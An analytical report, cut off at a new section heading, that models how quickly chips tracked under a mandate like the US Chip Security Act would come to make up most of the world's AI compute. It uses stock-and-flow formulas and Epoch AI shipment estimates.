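# How fast tracked chips would come to dominate AI compute after a chip-tracking mandate

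## What a chip-tracking mandate covers and what the projection measures

An AI chip is a processor optimised for the arithmetic of machine learning, mostly the multiplication of very large tables of numbers. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design others. AI developers and cloud companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres to train new models and run existing ones for users.

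The US government restricts sales of the most capable chips to China, but smugglers carry some there anyway. Since May 2025, members of Congress have been working on a tracking mandate, a law requiring AI chips to be locatable or registered from a set date. Any such law would apply only to chips that change hands after it takes effect, and buyers around the world will already own a great many by then. How much this weakens the law depends on how quickly new chips come to supply more compute than the old ones, which can be estimated.

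### Compute and how to count it

"Compute" here means computing capacity, the rate at which a set of chips can perform operations. The word can also mean a total quantity of arithmetic, such as the amount used to train a particular model.

A recent chip does several times the work of one from 2022, so AI compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of number of chips. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. A chip's value in H100e is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's peak rate, which is roughly 2,000 trillion a second. These operations are arithmetic on numbers stored in eight bits, a low precision that suits AI work. A chip that peaks at 5,000 trillion operations a second therefore counts as 2.5 H100e, and 1,000 of them count as 2,500.

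The H100e is a crude unit because it ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak rate as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, even though its larger and faster memory lets it run large models noticeably faster. This is tolerable for adding up the world's chips, but it may not be for judging which chips matter most to frontier AI, a question covered in a later section.

The installed stock is the combined computing power, measured in H100e, of all AI chips in working order at a given moment. Shipments, also measured in H100e, are the computing power of the new chips that manufacturers deliver over a period, such as a quarter or a year. Shipments add to the stock, and old chips that fail or are scrapped reduce it. A tracking mandate applies to shipments, but the worry about untracked chips concerns the stock. Even if every new chip is tracked from the first day of the mandate, almost none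 of the stock will be tracked at first.

### What tracking can mean

The simplest form of chip tracking is a sales registry, a database of which chips went to which buyer and where. It is cheap and needs no change to the chip, but it only records where a chip is supposed to be. If the buyer quietly resells the chip, the entry becomes wrong without anyone noticing.

Periodic inspections, in which an auditor visits the data centre and checks the chips against the list, close some of that gap. In a lighter version, called attestation, the company that runs the chips periodically certifies that it still has them all. Both are weak because they happen only at intervals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating hardware first, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short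 notice.

Ping-based location verification estimates where a chip is from how long signals take to travel between it and trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 1,500 kilometres from it. Several servers in different places narrow the area further, as long as nobody has copied the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers.

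### The Chip Security Act

The main real proposal for a chip-tracking mandate began as the *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the House version with three fellow Republicans and four Democrats. Both bills gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before they went abroad.

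Chip smuggling motivated the mandate. *Action Alert* (2026), an appeal for votes by the advocacy group FDD Action, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. FDD Action selects its evidence to support the bill, but nobody now seriously disputes that smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026.

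The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The committee was not divided, though sources differ on how it voted. *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, gave the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

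Huizenga also tried to add the mandate to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which now looks like the route most likely to succeed. Congress has passed this annual defence policy bill every year for more than half a century. He drafted one version of the mandate as an amendment in August 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), and a second followed in late June 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

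By mid-July the Senate was preparing to fold the measure into its own defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) names two related measures: the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns sales of chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the measures as "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

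In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said in an interview with MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's people had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so the claim rests on his recollection. It is consistent with Nvidia's announcement on 30 November that cloud providers outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

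Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to adding the bill. He first publicly supported the measures on 3 December 2026, according to the Politico report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills, and that Bloomberg expected negotiators to release the defence package within days. As of 4 December, the Act was close to passage, but its final wording was not public.

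### How the text changed

The wording has changed considerably in thirteen months, on points that any projection has to get right. All versions share three triggers: export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfer", a change of user or use within a foreign country.

| Version | Which chips | Which transactions | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
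| May 2025 bills | Chips and computers in the advanced-computing categories of US export control | Export, re-export, in-country transfer abroad | Within 180 days of enactment |
| August 2025 draft | The same categories, but only products marketed for AI data centres | The same | Within one year |
| March 2026 committee text | Advanced AI chips, without those exported for non-AI uses | The same | Within one year |
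| June 2026 amendment | Products designed or marketed for data centres; ordinary central processors and network switches are out | The same, with chips inside the United States expressly excluded | Assessment first, with a report within 210 days; proposed rules within 270 days; duty within one year |

As the transactions column shows, none of these texts attaches the duty to a sale as such. An American company that buys 50,000 chips for a data centre in Texas and keeps them there never triggers it. Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary, that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", describes the scope accurately. A later section considers what fraction of the world's new chips leaves the United States in the relevant sense. On a plain reading, the triggers also cover some existing chips, since an untracked chip already abroad would need a tracking mechanism if its owner re-exported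 it after the rule took effect.

The duty has also become looser. The 2025 bills required "location verification". The June 2026 amendment requires a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", chiefly a country under a US arms embargo. On-site audits and pings qualify, as do periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company if the Secretary is satisfied that it keeps continuous control of the chips. The Secretary may vary the mechanism by region and party, and may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because a future AI treaty could use it for verification. The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware or kill switches. Under this Act, "tracked" chips could therefore range from those that respond to pings from a server to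 those that a company lists in a yearly certificate.

The deadline has moved from 180 days to a year, which Rehman assumes is due to industry pressure. The delay lets another half-year of chips ship untracked, while shipments are growing every half-year. Stronger tracking might arrive four years after enactment, if it arrives at all, because the June amendment allows two years to assess possible enhancements and up to two more before the Secretary may require them. The Secretary can also waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness and enough foreign chips are available outside the rules to defeat them.

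If the president signs the defence bill at the end of December 2026, a one-year deadline will expire at the end of December 2027. The running example therefore sets mandate day, the day the duty takes effect, at 1 January 2028. The Commerce Department could act sooner, or it could miss the deadline, as agencies sometimes do.

### The question

The legacy stock is the chips that were delivered before mandate day, still work and remain outside tracking. The untracked share is the fraction of the whole installed stock, measured in H100e, made up of the legacy stock and any newer chips that the mandate misses. It starts close to 100% on mandate day and falls as tracked chips arrive and old ones wear out. The projection estimates how many years after mandate day the untracked share takes to reach 50%, 10%, 5% and 1%.

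Nobody appears to have published a projection of exactly this quantity, so the projection below is an original calculation from published estimates of its inputs. It applies to chip-tracking mandates in general. The Chip Security Act, which leaves out chips inside the United States, is a fairly narrow example.

Some of the four thresholds are harder to reach than others. Growth in the chip stock is enough to bring the untracked share down to 50%, but reaching 1% also requires that almost no new chips escape tracking. If 5% of new chips escape every year, the untracked share settles near 5%. Under some ordinary assumptions, it never reaches 1%. Even 1% could be a lot of compute. If the world's stock were, hypothetically, 100 million H100e, 1% of it would be a million H100e.

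If the world's computing power turns over fast, a government could pass an imperfect tracking law now and find within a few years that it covers most of the world's compute. If turnover is slow, there is a serious objection that the law comes too late, because the chips that worry people have already gone. There is then a stronger case for registering the old chips or adding tracking software to them, instead of waiting for them to become irrelevant.

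How low the untracked share of compute must fall depends on what the tracking is for. Tracking only new chips is good enough for catching smugglers, since the newest chips are the ones most worth smuggling. Verifying an international limit on large training runs is harder, because a government that meant to cheat would use whatever untracked chips it could gather. For that purpose, the dates when the untracked share falls to 5% and 1% matter far more than the date when tracked chips become the majority.

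## How to calculate the tracked share

A stock-and-flow model gives the tracked share. Shipments add to the installed stock, and chips leave it when they fail or their owners scrap them. The coverage rate is the fraction of shipments that are tracked from the day the mandate takes effect. After that day, the legacy stock can only shrink, and its share of the total shrinks much faster because the total is growing.

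### A version in round numbers

Suppose the installed stock of AI compute is 100 units on mandate day and grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the pace in recent estimates, which the next section examines. Suppose also that every new chip is tracked. The table shows the pre-mandate stock over five years, first if owners retire none of it and then if they retire 20% of it each year.

| Years after mandate day | Installed stock | Legacy stock, no retirement | Legacy share | Legacy stock, 20% retired a year | Legacy share |
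|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 250 | 100 | 40% | 80 | 32% |
| 2 | 625 | 100 | 16% | 64 | 10% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 100 | 6.4% | 51 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 3,906 | 100 | 2.6% | 41 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 9,766 | 100 | 1.0% | 33 | 0.3% |

If no chips are retired, the legacy stock is still 100 units after five years, and its share has fallen to 1% only because so many new chips have been added.

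Total growth is the same in the retirement columns, so manufacturers have to ship 170 units in the first year instead of 150 to replace the 20 retired. Each retirement therefore raises the tracked share both by removing an untracked chip and by bringing in a tracked one. If manufacturers shipped only 150 units, the stock would reach 230 and the legacy share after a year would be 35% instead of 32%.

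A 20% rate may be too high. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites market data showing that an H100 costs more to rent now than several years ago. Owners who can rent out an old chip at that price have little reason to scrap it.

### The general formula

The table is a special case of a formula with three inputs: the growth rate g, the retirement rate d and the coverage rate c. Growth and retirement are continuous rates, calculated from the natural logarithms (ln) of the yearly multiples. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, g = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If 20% of the stock retires each year, d = −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

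Let S be the installed stock. If it grows at rate g, it gains a net gS a year. Owners retire dS a year, so manufacturers must ship (g + d)S a year to cover both retirements and growth.

Call the tracked compute T. It gains c(g + d)S a year from shipments, and it loses dT a year, since tracked chips wear out too. The tracked share is u = T/S. Three things change it: new tracked chips raise it by c(g + d) a year, retirement lowers it by du, and the growth of the whole stock dilutes it by gu. Adding these up gives

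rate of change of u = (g + d)(c − u).

So the tracked share always moves towards the coverage rate, quickly while the gap is wide and slowly once it is narrow. Starting from zero on mandate day, the solution after t years is

tracked share = c(1 − e^(−(g + d)t)),

where e is the constant 2.718. With full coverage and the rates above, g + d is 1.14. After one year e^(−1.14) is 0.32, which is the 32% in the table.

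Under full coverage the formula also runs backwards, to give the time at which the untracked share has fallen to some level x:

t = ln(1/x)/(g + d).

Each tenfold cut in the untracked share takes the same amount of time. With 2.5-fold annual growth and no retirement, tracked chips become the majority after nine months, and the untracked share falls to 10% after 2.5 years and 1% after 5.0. With 20% annual retirement, these milestones come after a little over seven months, 2.0 years and 4.0 years.

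If coverage c is below 100%, the untracked share is (1 − c) + c·e^(−(g + d)t), so it falls more slowly and levels off at 1 − c. The time to reach an untracked share of x becomes ln(c/(x − (1 − c)))/(g + d), which has an answer only when x is larger than 1 − c. With 95% coverage and 20% retirement, the untracked share takes 2.6 years to fall to 10%, compared with 2.0 years under full coverage.

Coverage depends on how many factories make the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates tracking new production as considerably easier than tracking chips already sold, because a small number of factories make almost all the chips. It adds that a more diffuse supply chain would make new production substantially harder to track. That would lower c in the formula, which growth cannot make up for.

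The formula also assumes that tracked chips stay tracked. If smuggling and tampering remove a further 5% of tracked compute from the system each year, the maximum tracked share drops from 100% to about 96% at the turnover rate above. Faster turnover raises this maximum, because more new tracked chips are added for each one that escapes.

Since shipments are (g + d)S, the sum g + d is yearly shipments divided by the installed stock. If this ratio is steady, an analyst does not need to estimate growth and retirement separately. Under steady growth, the tracked share two years after a mandate with full coverage equals the fraction of today's stock that manufacturers delivered in the past two years, so an analyst can forecast the tracked share from the current ages of installed chips.

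### When growth or retirement is not steady

The formula holds only if the stock grows at the same rate every year after mandate day, chips of every age retire at the same rate, and coverage stays constant. Most published figures are for shipments, which grow at the same rate as the stock only if shipments have grown at a steady rate for years before mandate day and continue at that rate afterwards.

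All of this can fail, for example if buyers rush to take delivery before the duty starts. If they took a quarter of the first year's 150 units early, the legacy stock would be 137.5 units, and the untracked share a year later would be 55% instead of 40%.

The replacement is a sum over cohorts, a cohort being all the compute delivered in one year. Each cohort has a survival curve, the fraction still working at each age. For any later year the steps are:

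1. Multiply each cohort's shipments by the fraction that survives at its current age.
2. Add up the results for all cohorts, which gives the installed stock.
3. Add them up again, this time counting all of each cohort from before mandate day and only the part that escapes tracking, 1 − c, of each cohort after it.
4. Divide the second total by the first to get the untracked share.

Suppose shipments grew 2.5-fold a year until the mandate, reaching 100 units in the last year before it, and grow 1.5-fold a year afterward. All chips shipped after the mandate are tracked. Every chip still works at age two, counting from the end of the year it shipped. The share still working is 90% at age three, 70% at four, 40% at five, 10% at six and zero at seven. These survival figures are invented for illustration.

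| Years after mandate day | Legacy compute still working | Tracked compute | Untracked share | Untracked share if no chip ever retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 150 | 52% | 53% |
| 2 | 150 | 375 | 29% | 31% |
| 3 | 125 | 713 | 15% | 19% |
| 4 | 88 | 1,204 | 7% | 12% |
| 5 | 44 | 1,911 | 2% | 8% |

The simple formula doesn't match this path at either growth rate. With no retirement, 2.5-fold growth would put the untracked share at 40% after one year and 1% after five, which is too low. Growth of 1.5-fold would put it at 67% and 13%, which is too high. The boom before mandate day left shipments very large compared with the stock, so the stock nearly doubles in the first year even though shipments rise by only half.

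Chip lifetimes hardly affect the tracked share at first. About 60% of the legacy stock on mandate day is less than a year old, and almost none of it retires in the first two years. By the fifth year lifetimes have a large effect, and the untracked share is 2% if the calculation includes retirement and 8% if it doesn't. A constant 20% annual retirement rate gets this pattern wrong because it retires new chips as fast as old ones.

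The cohort method also handles coverage that builds up gradually. Chip designs change every year or two, and makers may keep selling old designs without a tracking feature. Suppose none of the chips shipped in the first year have the feature, half of those shipped in the second year do, and all of them do from the third year on. With 2.5-fold annual growth and no retirement, the untracked share is then 28% after three years, compared with 6.4% under full coverage from the start. After that it falls at the same rate as under full coverage, but about 1.6 years behind.

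### Mistakes that move the answer

Counting chips instead of compute makes the legacy share look too large and fall too slowly, because it doesn't account for how fast the new chips are. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and each year's chips are 1.5 times as powerful as the last, the number of chips grows only 1.67-fold. After three years the old chips are 22% of all chips but 6.4% of all compute. Chip counts are still the right measure for an inspectorate planning visits, because inspectors have to find the physical chips.

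Misreading "growth" can cause three errors. One reader may take "grows 2.5-fold" to mean that makers ship 2.5 times the old stock in a year. A stock of 100 then ends the first year at 350 instead of 250, and the legacy share comes out at 29% instead of 40%. Another may put growth of 150% a year into the exponential as g = 1.5 instead of 0.92, and get 22%. The third error, using the growth of shipments for the growth of the stock, is harder to spot because the two are equal in steady conditions. Listing the stock at each year-end and dividing each figure by the one before reveals all three.

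Counting from the day the law is signed, instead of from mandate day, is probably the easiest mistake to make with the Chip Security Act. In the running example, mandate day comes a year after signing. During that year, 2.5-fold growth takes the stock from 100 to 250, all of it untracked, so the untracked share stays at 100%. Counting from signing gives an untracked share of 16% at the end of 2028, when the right figure is 40%.

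*AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated chip deliveries from the research group Epoch AI, calls H100e an imperfect proxy because the figures come from specification sheets. If new chips deliver only 70% as much useful work per H100e as old ones, the legacy share after three years is about 9% instead of 6.4%. The calculation is likely to understate the legacy share in this way whenever a new generation's peak rate has risen much more than its measured speed on real models. It can also overstate the legacy share if old chips lack the memory for the largest models.

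Epoch AI counts chips that are delivered and ready to install, but they may take a while to come online. If the lag is six months, 10% of the compute running after three years is untracked, because the chips running then are the ones that had been delivered six months earlier.

Uncertainty about the size of the world's stock affects the tracked share only when the errors differ between years or between makers. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two, but if every year's estimate were 30% too high, the tracked share would stay the same, because the error cancels in the division. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips, so the projection would become less certain if Amazon gained market share.

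### Earlier claims about turnover

Writers on compute governance have argued for several years that old chips will come to matter less, mostly without giving numbers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that even if every new AI chip carries a governance mechanism, a significant fraction of the world's compute will lie outside any such regime for a "substantial transition period", but that this fraction will decline as the new chips spread. Gomes compares this with the phase-outs of ozone-destroying chemicals and leaded petrol, which also took several years.

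The formula supports the argument, including the condition that all new chips take part, but the comparison understates how fast the tracked share would rise. If a fleet of cars grows 3% a year and loses 7% a year to scrapping (illustrative figures), g + d is about 0.10, and the old cars take more than 22 years to fall to 10% of the fleet. If AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, untracked chips fall to 10% of the total in two and a half years, even if none wears out.

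Epoch AI comes closest to quantifying turnover. In its documentation, it explains that it can safely ignore chips from before about 2022 because the last two years of shipments would be "a large majority" of all compute even if chips lasted forever. By the formula, two years of shipments make up 84% of the stock if it grows 2.5-fold a year, 75% if it doubles each year, and two thirds if it grows 1.73-fold. The claim therefore holds unless growth slows a great deal.

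It also leaves chip retirements out of its totals, on the grounds that they probably have only a small effect on the cumulative stock. That is right for the stock, but leaving them out would overstate the untracked share. In the fifth year of the cohort example, retirement lowers the total by about 9% but cuts the untracked share by more than two thirds, because retired chips are nearly all old and, in the early years of a mandate, the old chips are the untracked ones.

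CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every data-centre AI chip, which is much more ambitious than location pings, and estimated that developing it would take 18 months to four years. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the same study estimated a further four years for "sufficiently widespread deployment". Neither paper defines "sufficiently". If no chips retire, the formula gives a share of about 94% after four years when the stock doubles every year, and 97% when it grows 2.5-fold a year. Four years is therefore a reasonable estimate for near-complete coverage, but much too long if a bare majority is enough.

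Development time matters more than it appears to, because chips without the module keep shipping until it is ready. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the unequipped stock grows about fourfold in 18 months and 39-fold in four years. The tracked share follows the same curve after mandate day in both cases, but each percentage point represents about ten times as much compute if development takes four years.

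*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting newsletter article, is more pessimistic. It suggests that reproducing the compute at major data centres would take perhaps three to five years, and that banning only new designs that lack the mechanism, then waiting for old chips to become uncompetitive, would be "very slow". Three to five years is hard to reconcile with current growth of 2.5-fold a year, at which makers ship as much compute as the whole existing stock in about nine months. The estimate might hold if most new chips went into expansion and owners kept the old ones running, but then the old chips' share would still fall quickly.

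"Very slow" is fairer, since makers could keep producing old designs under that policy. How slow depends on how long buyers want them. In the example above, gradual coverage caused a delay of 1.6 years. The article predicts that a ban on producing chips without the mechanism, which is closer to a tracking mandate, would be enough on its own for equipped chips to dominate eventually.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for secure processors that check how AI chips are used, suggests the opposite. It warns that AI development after 2030 may run on hardware and infrastructure built between 2025 and 2030, and concludes that the processors probably need to be in use at scale by 2027 or sooner. The warning is plausible for buildings and power connections, but it holds for chips only if shipments stop growing. With continued 2.5-fold annual growth,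 all the chips delivered by the end of 2030 would make up 16% of the stock two years later. If shipments levelled off at their 2030 rate, the share would be about 45%, not counting retirements. Anyone who expects the building boom to end around 2030 therefore has good reason to want an early mandate day.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for verifying rules on large training runs. It noted that many chips already sold might be impossible to retrofit or even locate, and that their importance "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the world's compute grew only at that pace and no chips were retired, these legacy chips' share of the total would fall gradually, taking 6.6 years to reach 10% and 13 years to reach 1%. The actual stock grows much faster because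 companies buy many more chips each year as well as better ones.

Shavit also raised a problem that growth does not solve. A verifier can't be sure of detecting training runs small enough to fit on unmonitored chips, and that size depends on the amount of untracked compute, whatever its share. In the round-number table with no retirement, that amount never falls. Even with 20% retired each year, about half of it is left after three years. Shavit's partial answer is that the most advanced training runs, which matter most, are likely to need large quantities of monitorable chips. That helps if the rule concerns the frontier, which moves up as the stock grows, but not if the rule sets a fixed limit, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how many AI chips governments could not quickly locate and bring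 under monitoring. For a fixed limit, that number matters more than any percentage, and an estimate of it has to start from how much compute the world will have on mandate day.

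## How much compute exists and how fast shipments grow

Nobody keeps a public count of the world's AI chips. Most chip designers do not disclose how many they sell, so researchers have to estimate the total from financial figures. Epoch AI has produced the most detailed such estimates.

### From revenue to H100e

Nvidia makes over 60% of the world's AI compute and discloses more than its rivals, so it best illustrates how the estimate works. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the "compute" revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, which covers AI chips and some of the server equipment around them. The analysts deduct the 1–5% that probably comes from software and cloud services, then divide the rest among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get the number of chips, then multiply that number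 by the model's H100e rating to get the compute.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper. Epoch AI assumes that a Blackwell chip cost $33,000 to $42,000, which implies 262,000 to 333,000 chips, or about 297,000 at the midpoint price of about $37,000. The main model, the B200, counts as 2.53 H100e, so 297,000 chips come to about 750,000 H100e.

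Price is the least reliable input. Published H100 prices range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for a bare chip and others are for one chip's share of a complete server. Nvidia sells both, and its revenue figure combines them.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang disclosed in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too few. Epoch may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper or set the Blackwell price too high. The two errors partly cancel in H100e, where the model's total of 10.7 million is about 7% below the 11.6 million implied by Huang's figures.

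Sales by the other makers are harder to estimate. Google buys its AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings and the price per chip from production costs and profit margins. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. These estimates have proportionally wider error ranges. The 90% interval for sales of Nvidia's B200 in early 2025 is 444,000 to 609,000 chips, while the interval for Google's TPU v7 in the third quarter of 2025 is 24,000 to 78,000.

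Estimates for a single chip can change a lot. In March 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after switching to Amazon's own disclosure. This lowered the world total by only about 0.7 million H100e, or less than 4%.

### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI's sales table begins in 2022 for Nvidia and Google, and in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. It omits Nvidia's L40, a lesser data-centre chip, and gaming cards, which some AI developers use. It also omits Nvidia's 2020 and 2021 sales of the A100, from the generation before Hopper.

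The late start of the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei matters most. Epoch AI puts them at under 10% of chip production in early 2024, but its table shows them supplying about a quarter of the compute shipped that quarter, and their share would still be above 20% after the Trainium2 cut. The stock at the end of 2023 was therefore probably larger than the table implies, and growth in 2024 was probably slower. Compute from all makers in the table rose 4.1-fold that year, while compute from Nvidia and Google alone rose 3.1-fold.

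The cutoff for what counts as an AI chip matters much less. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, counts only chips with at least about a quarter of the H100's performance. Applying that floor to Epoch AI's table would remove roughly a quarter of the chips but only about 5% of the compute. Lawmakers could likewise exempt weak chips from a tracking mandate with little effect on how much compute it covers.

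### The stock and its growth

Adding up Epoch AI's table gives the first three rows here. The 2025 totals are rounded, because the table's last quarter is incomplete.

| Year | Chips shipped (millions) | H100e per chip | Compute shipped (million H100e) | Stock at year-end (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 2.3 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 8.5 | 0.63 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
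| 2025 | 7.7 to September | 1.26 to September | about 13 | about 20 |

The total for the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also estimates that the stock grew about threefold that year. Not all of these chips were running. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

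*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that quarterly sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia began selling the H100 in bulk after ChatGPT's release.

Epoch AI's earlier headline figure, from January 2026, was higher, at 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). It came from fitting one exponential curve to every quarter since 2022, so the 2023 surge steepened the whole curve. The newer estimate starts after the surge. The gap in the early data probably raised the earlier figure too. If AMD, Amazon and Huawei had supplied the same share of compute before 2024 as they did afterwards, the fitted rate would have been about 3.0. A projection for 2028 should use the newer figure. The older one is still in circulation, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026)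 used a similar rate, 3.4-fold, as late as May.

Stock and shipments have grown at different rates since the surge, as they did after the boom in the cohort example. The stock grew 4.4-fold in 2024 (somewhat less if the missing makers are added) and 2.9-fold in 2025. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year and that the capacity to run AI agents grew much more. Stock and shipments are now growing at nearly the same rate, so the simple formula should work better from now on than it would have in 2024.

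Li's figure also gives a more recent starting point. The sales table shows about 12.6 million H100e in mid-2025, or a little over 12 million after the Trainium2 correction. Growing 2.6-fold over the next year, the stock would reach about 32 million H100e by mid-2026. Starting from 20 million at the end of 2025 and growing 2.5-fold a year gives almost the same number.

### More chips or faster chips

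Compute grows because makers ship more chips and newer chips are faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the largest AI computing clusters, found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. Superintelligence's newsletter summary of the study, *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, reports that the number of chips in those systems grew 1.6-fold a year, so performance per chip must have grown nearly 1.6-fold a year as well.

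If the world's stock follows the same pattern and no chips are retired, old chips would fall to 10% of all chips 4.9 years after mandate day and to 1% after 9.8 years. Their share of compute would fall to 10% in 2.5 years.

The split between growth in the number of chips and growth in performance per chip is not stable. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that chip performance in 16-bit operations improved by 36% a year over the long run, with further gains from low-precision formats. If compute still grew 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips would then grow 1.8-fold a year, and old chips would fall to 10% of the count in 3.8 years.

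In 2025 most of the growth came from better chips. Makers shipped only 29% more chips in the first nine months than in the same months of 2024, but the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful, because Blackwell was replacing Hopper and Google was phasing out production of its weakest TPU. Volume mattered more in 2026. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, while their combined compute doubled, so most of that increase came from volume.

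### A mandate that began in 2024 or 2025

The sales data allow a test of the method on past years. Suppose a tracking mandate had taken effect on 1 January 2024 or 1 January 2025 and had covered every chip sold from then on. The table shows how much of the stock would have remained untracked, assuming no chips were retired.

| Pretend mandate day | Legacy stock | Date of check | Untracked share of compute | Untracked share of chips |
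|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | 1.6 million H100e in 3.2 million chips | End of 2024 | 23% | 27% |
| 1 January 2024 | the same | End of September 2025 | 9.5% | 16% |
| 1 January 2025 | 6.9 million H100e in 11.6 million chips | End of September 2025 | 42% | 60% |

Tracked chips would have supplied most of the world's compute within five months of the 2024 mandate and within seven months of the 2025 mandate. At the end of 2025, when the world's stock of compute was about 20 million H100e, untracked chips would have made up about 8% of it under the 2024 mandate and 34% under the 2025 mandate.

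The table understates the untracked share after a 2024 mandate because it omits many older chips. If AMD, Amazon and Huawei had supplied a quarter of all compute before 2024, the legacy stock would have been 2.1 million H100e instead of 1.6 million, and the untracked share would have been 28% at the end of 2024 and 12% in September 2025. The error in the Nvidia model instead overstates the untracked share. Correcting the counts to match Huang's disclosure, and assuming that the missing Blackwells shipped in 2025 and the surplus Hoppers were older, lowers the share nine months after the 2025 mandate from 42% to about 38%. Neither correction changes the general picture. The estimates also assume full coverage, which is a much bigger simplification than either error, since no real mandate would have reached Huawei's chips in China.

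On 1 January 2025, the steady-growth formula with 2.5-fold annual growth would have forecast an untracked share of 40% at the end of the year. The cohort method would have forecast 34%, which was the actual share. Makers had shipped 5.3 million H100e in 2024, so 2.5-fold growth implied about 13 million in 2025. The formula's forecast was too high because it assumes that the latest year's shipments are 60% of the stock, the steady-state value at that growth rate, but 2024 shipments were 77%.

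But nobody knew on that day that shipments would grow 2.5-fold. Extending the 4.1-fold growth of 2024 would have produced a forecast of 24%, ten points too low, and using 3.3-fold growth would have produced 28%. The method's arithmetic is sound, but the accuracy of its forecasts depends on the growth rate used.

### What could change growth before and after 2028

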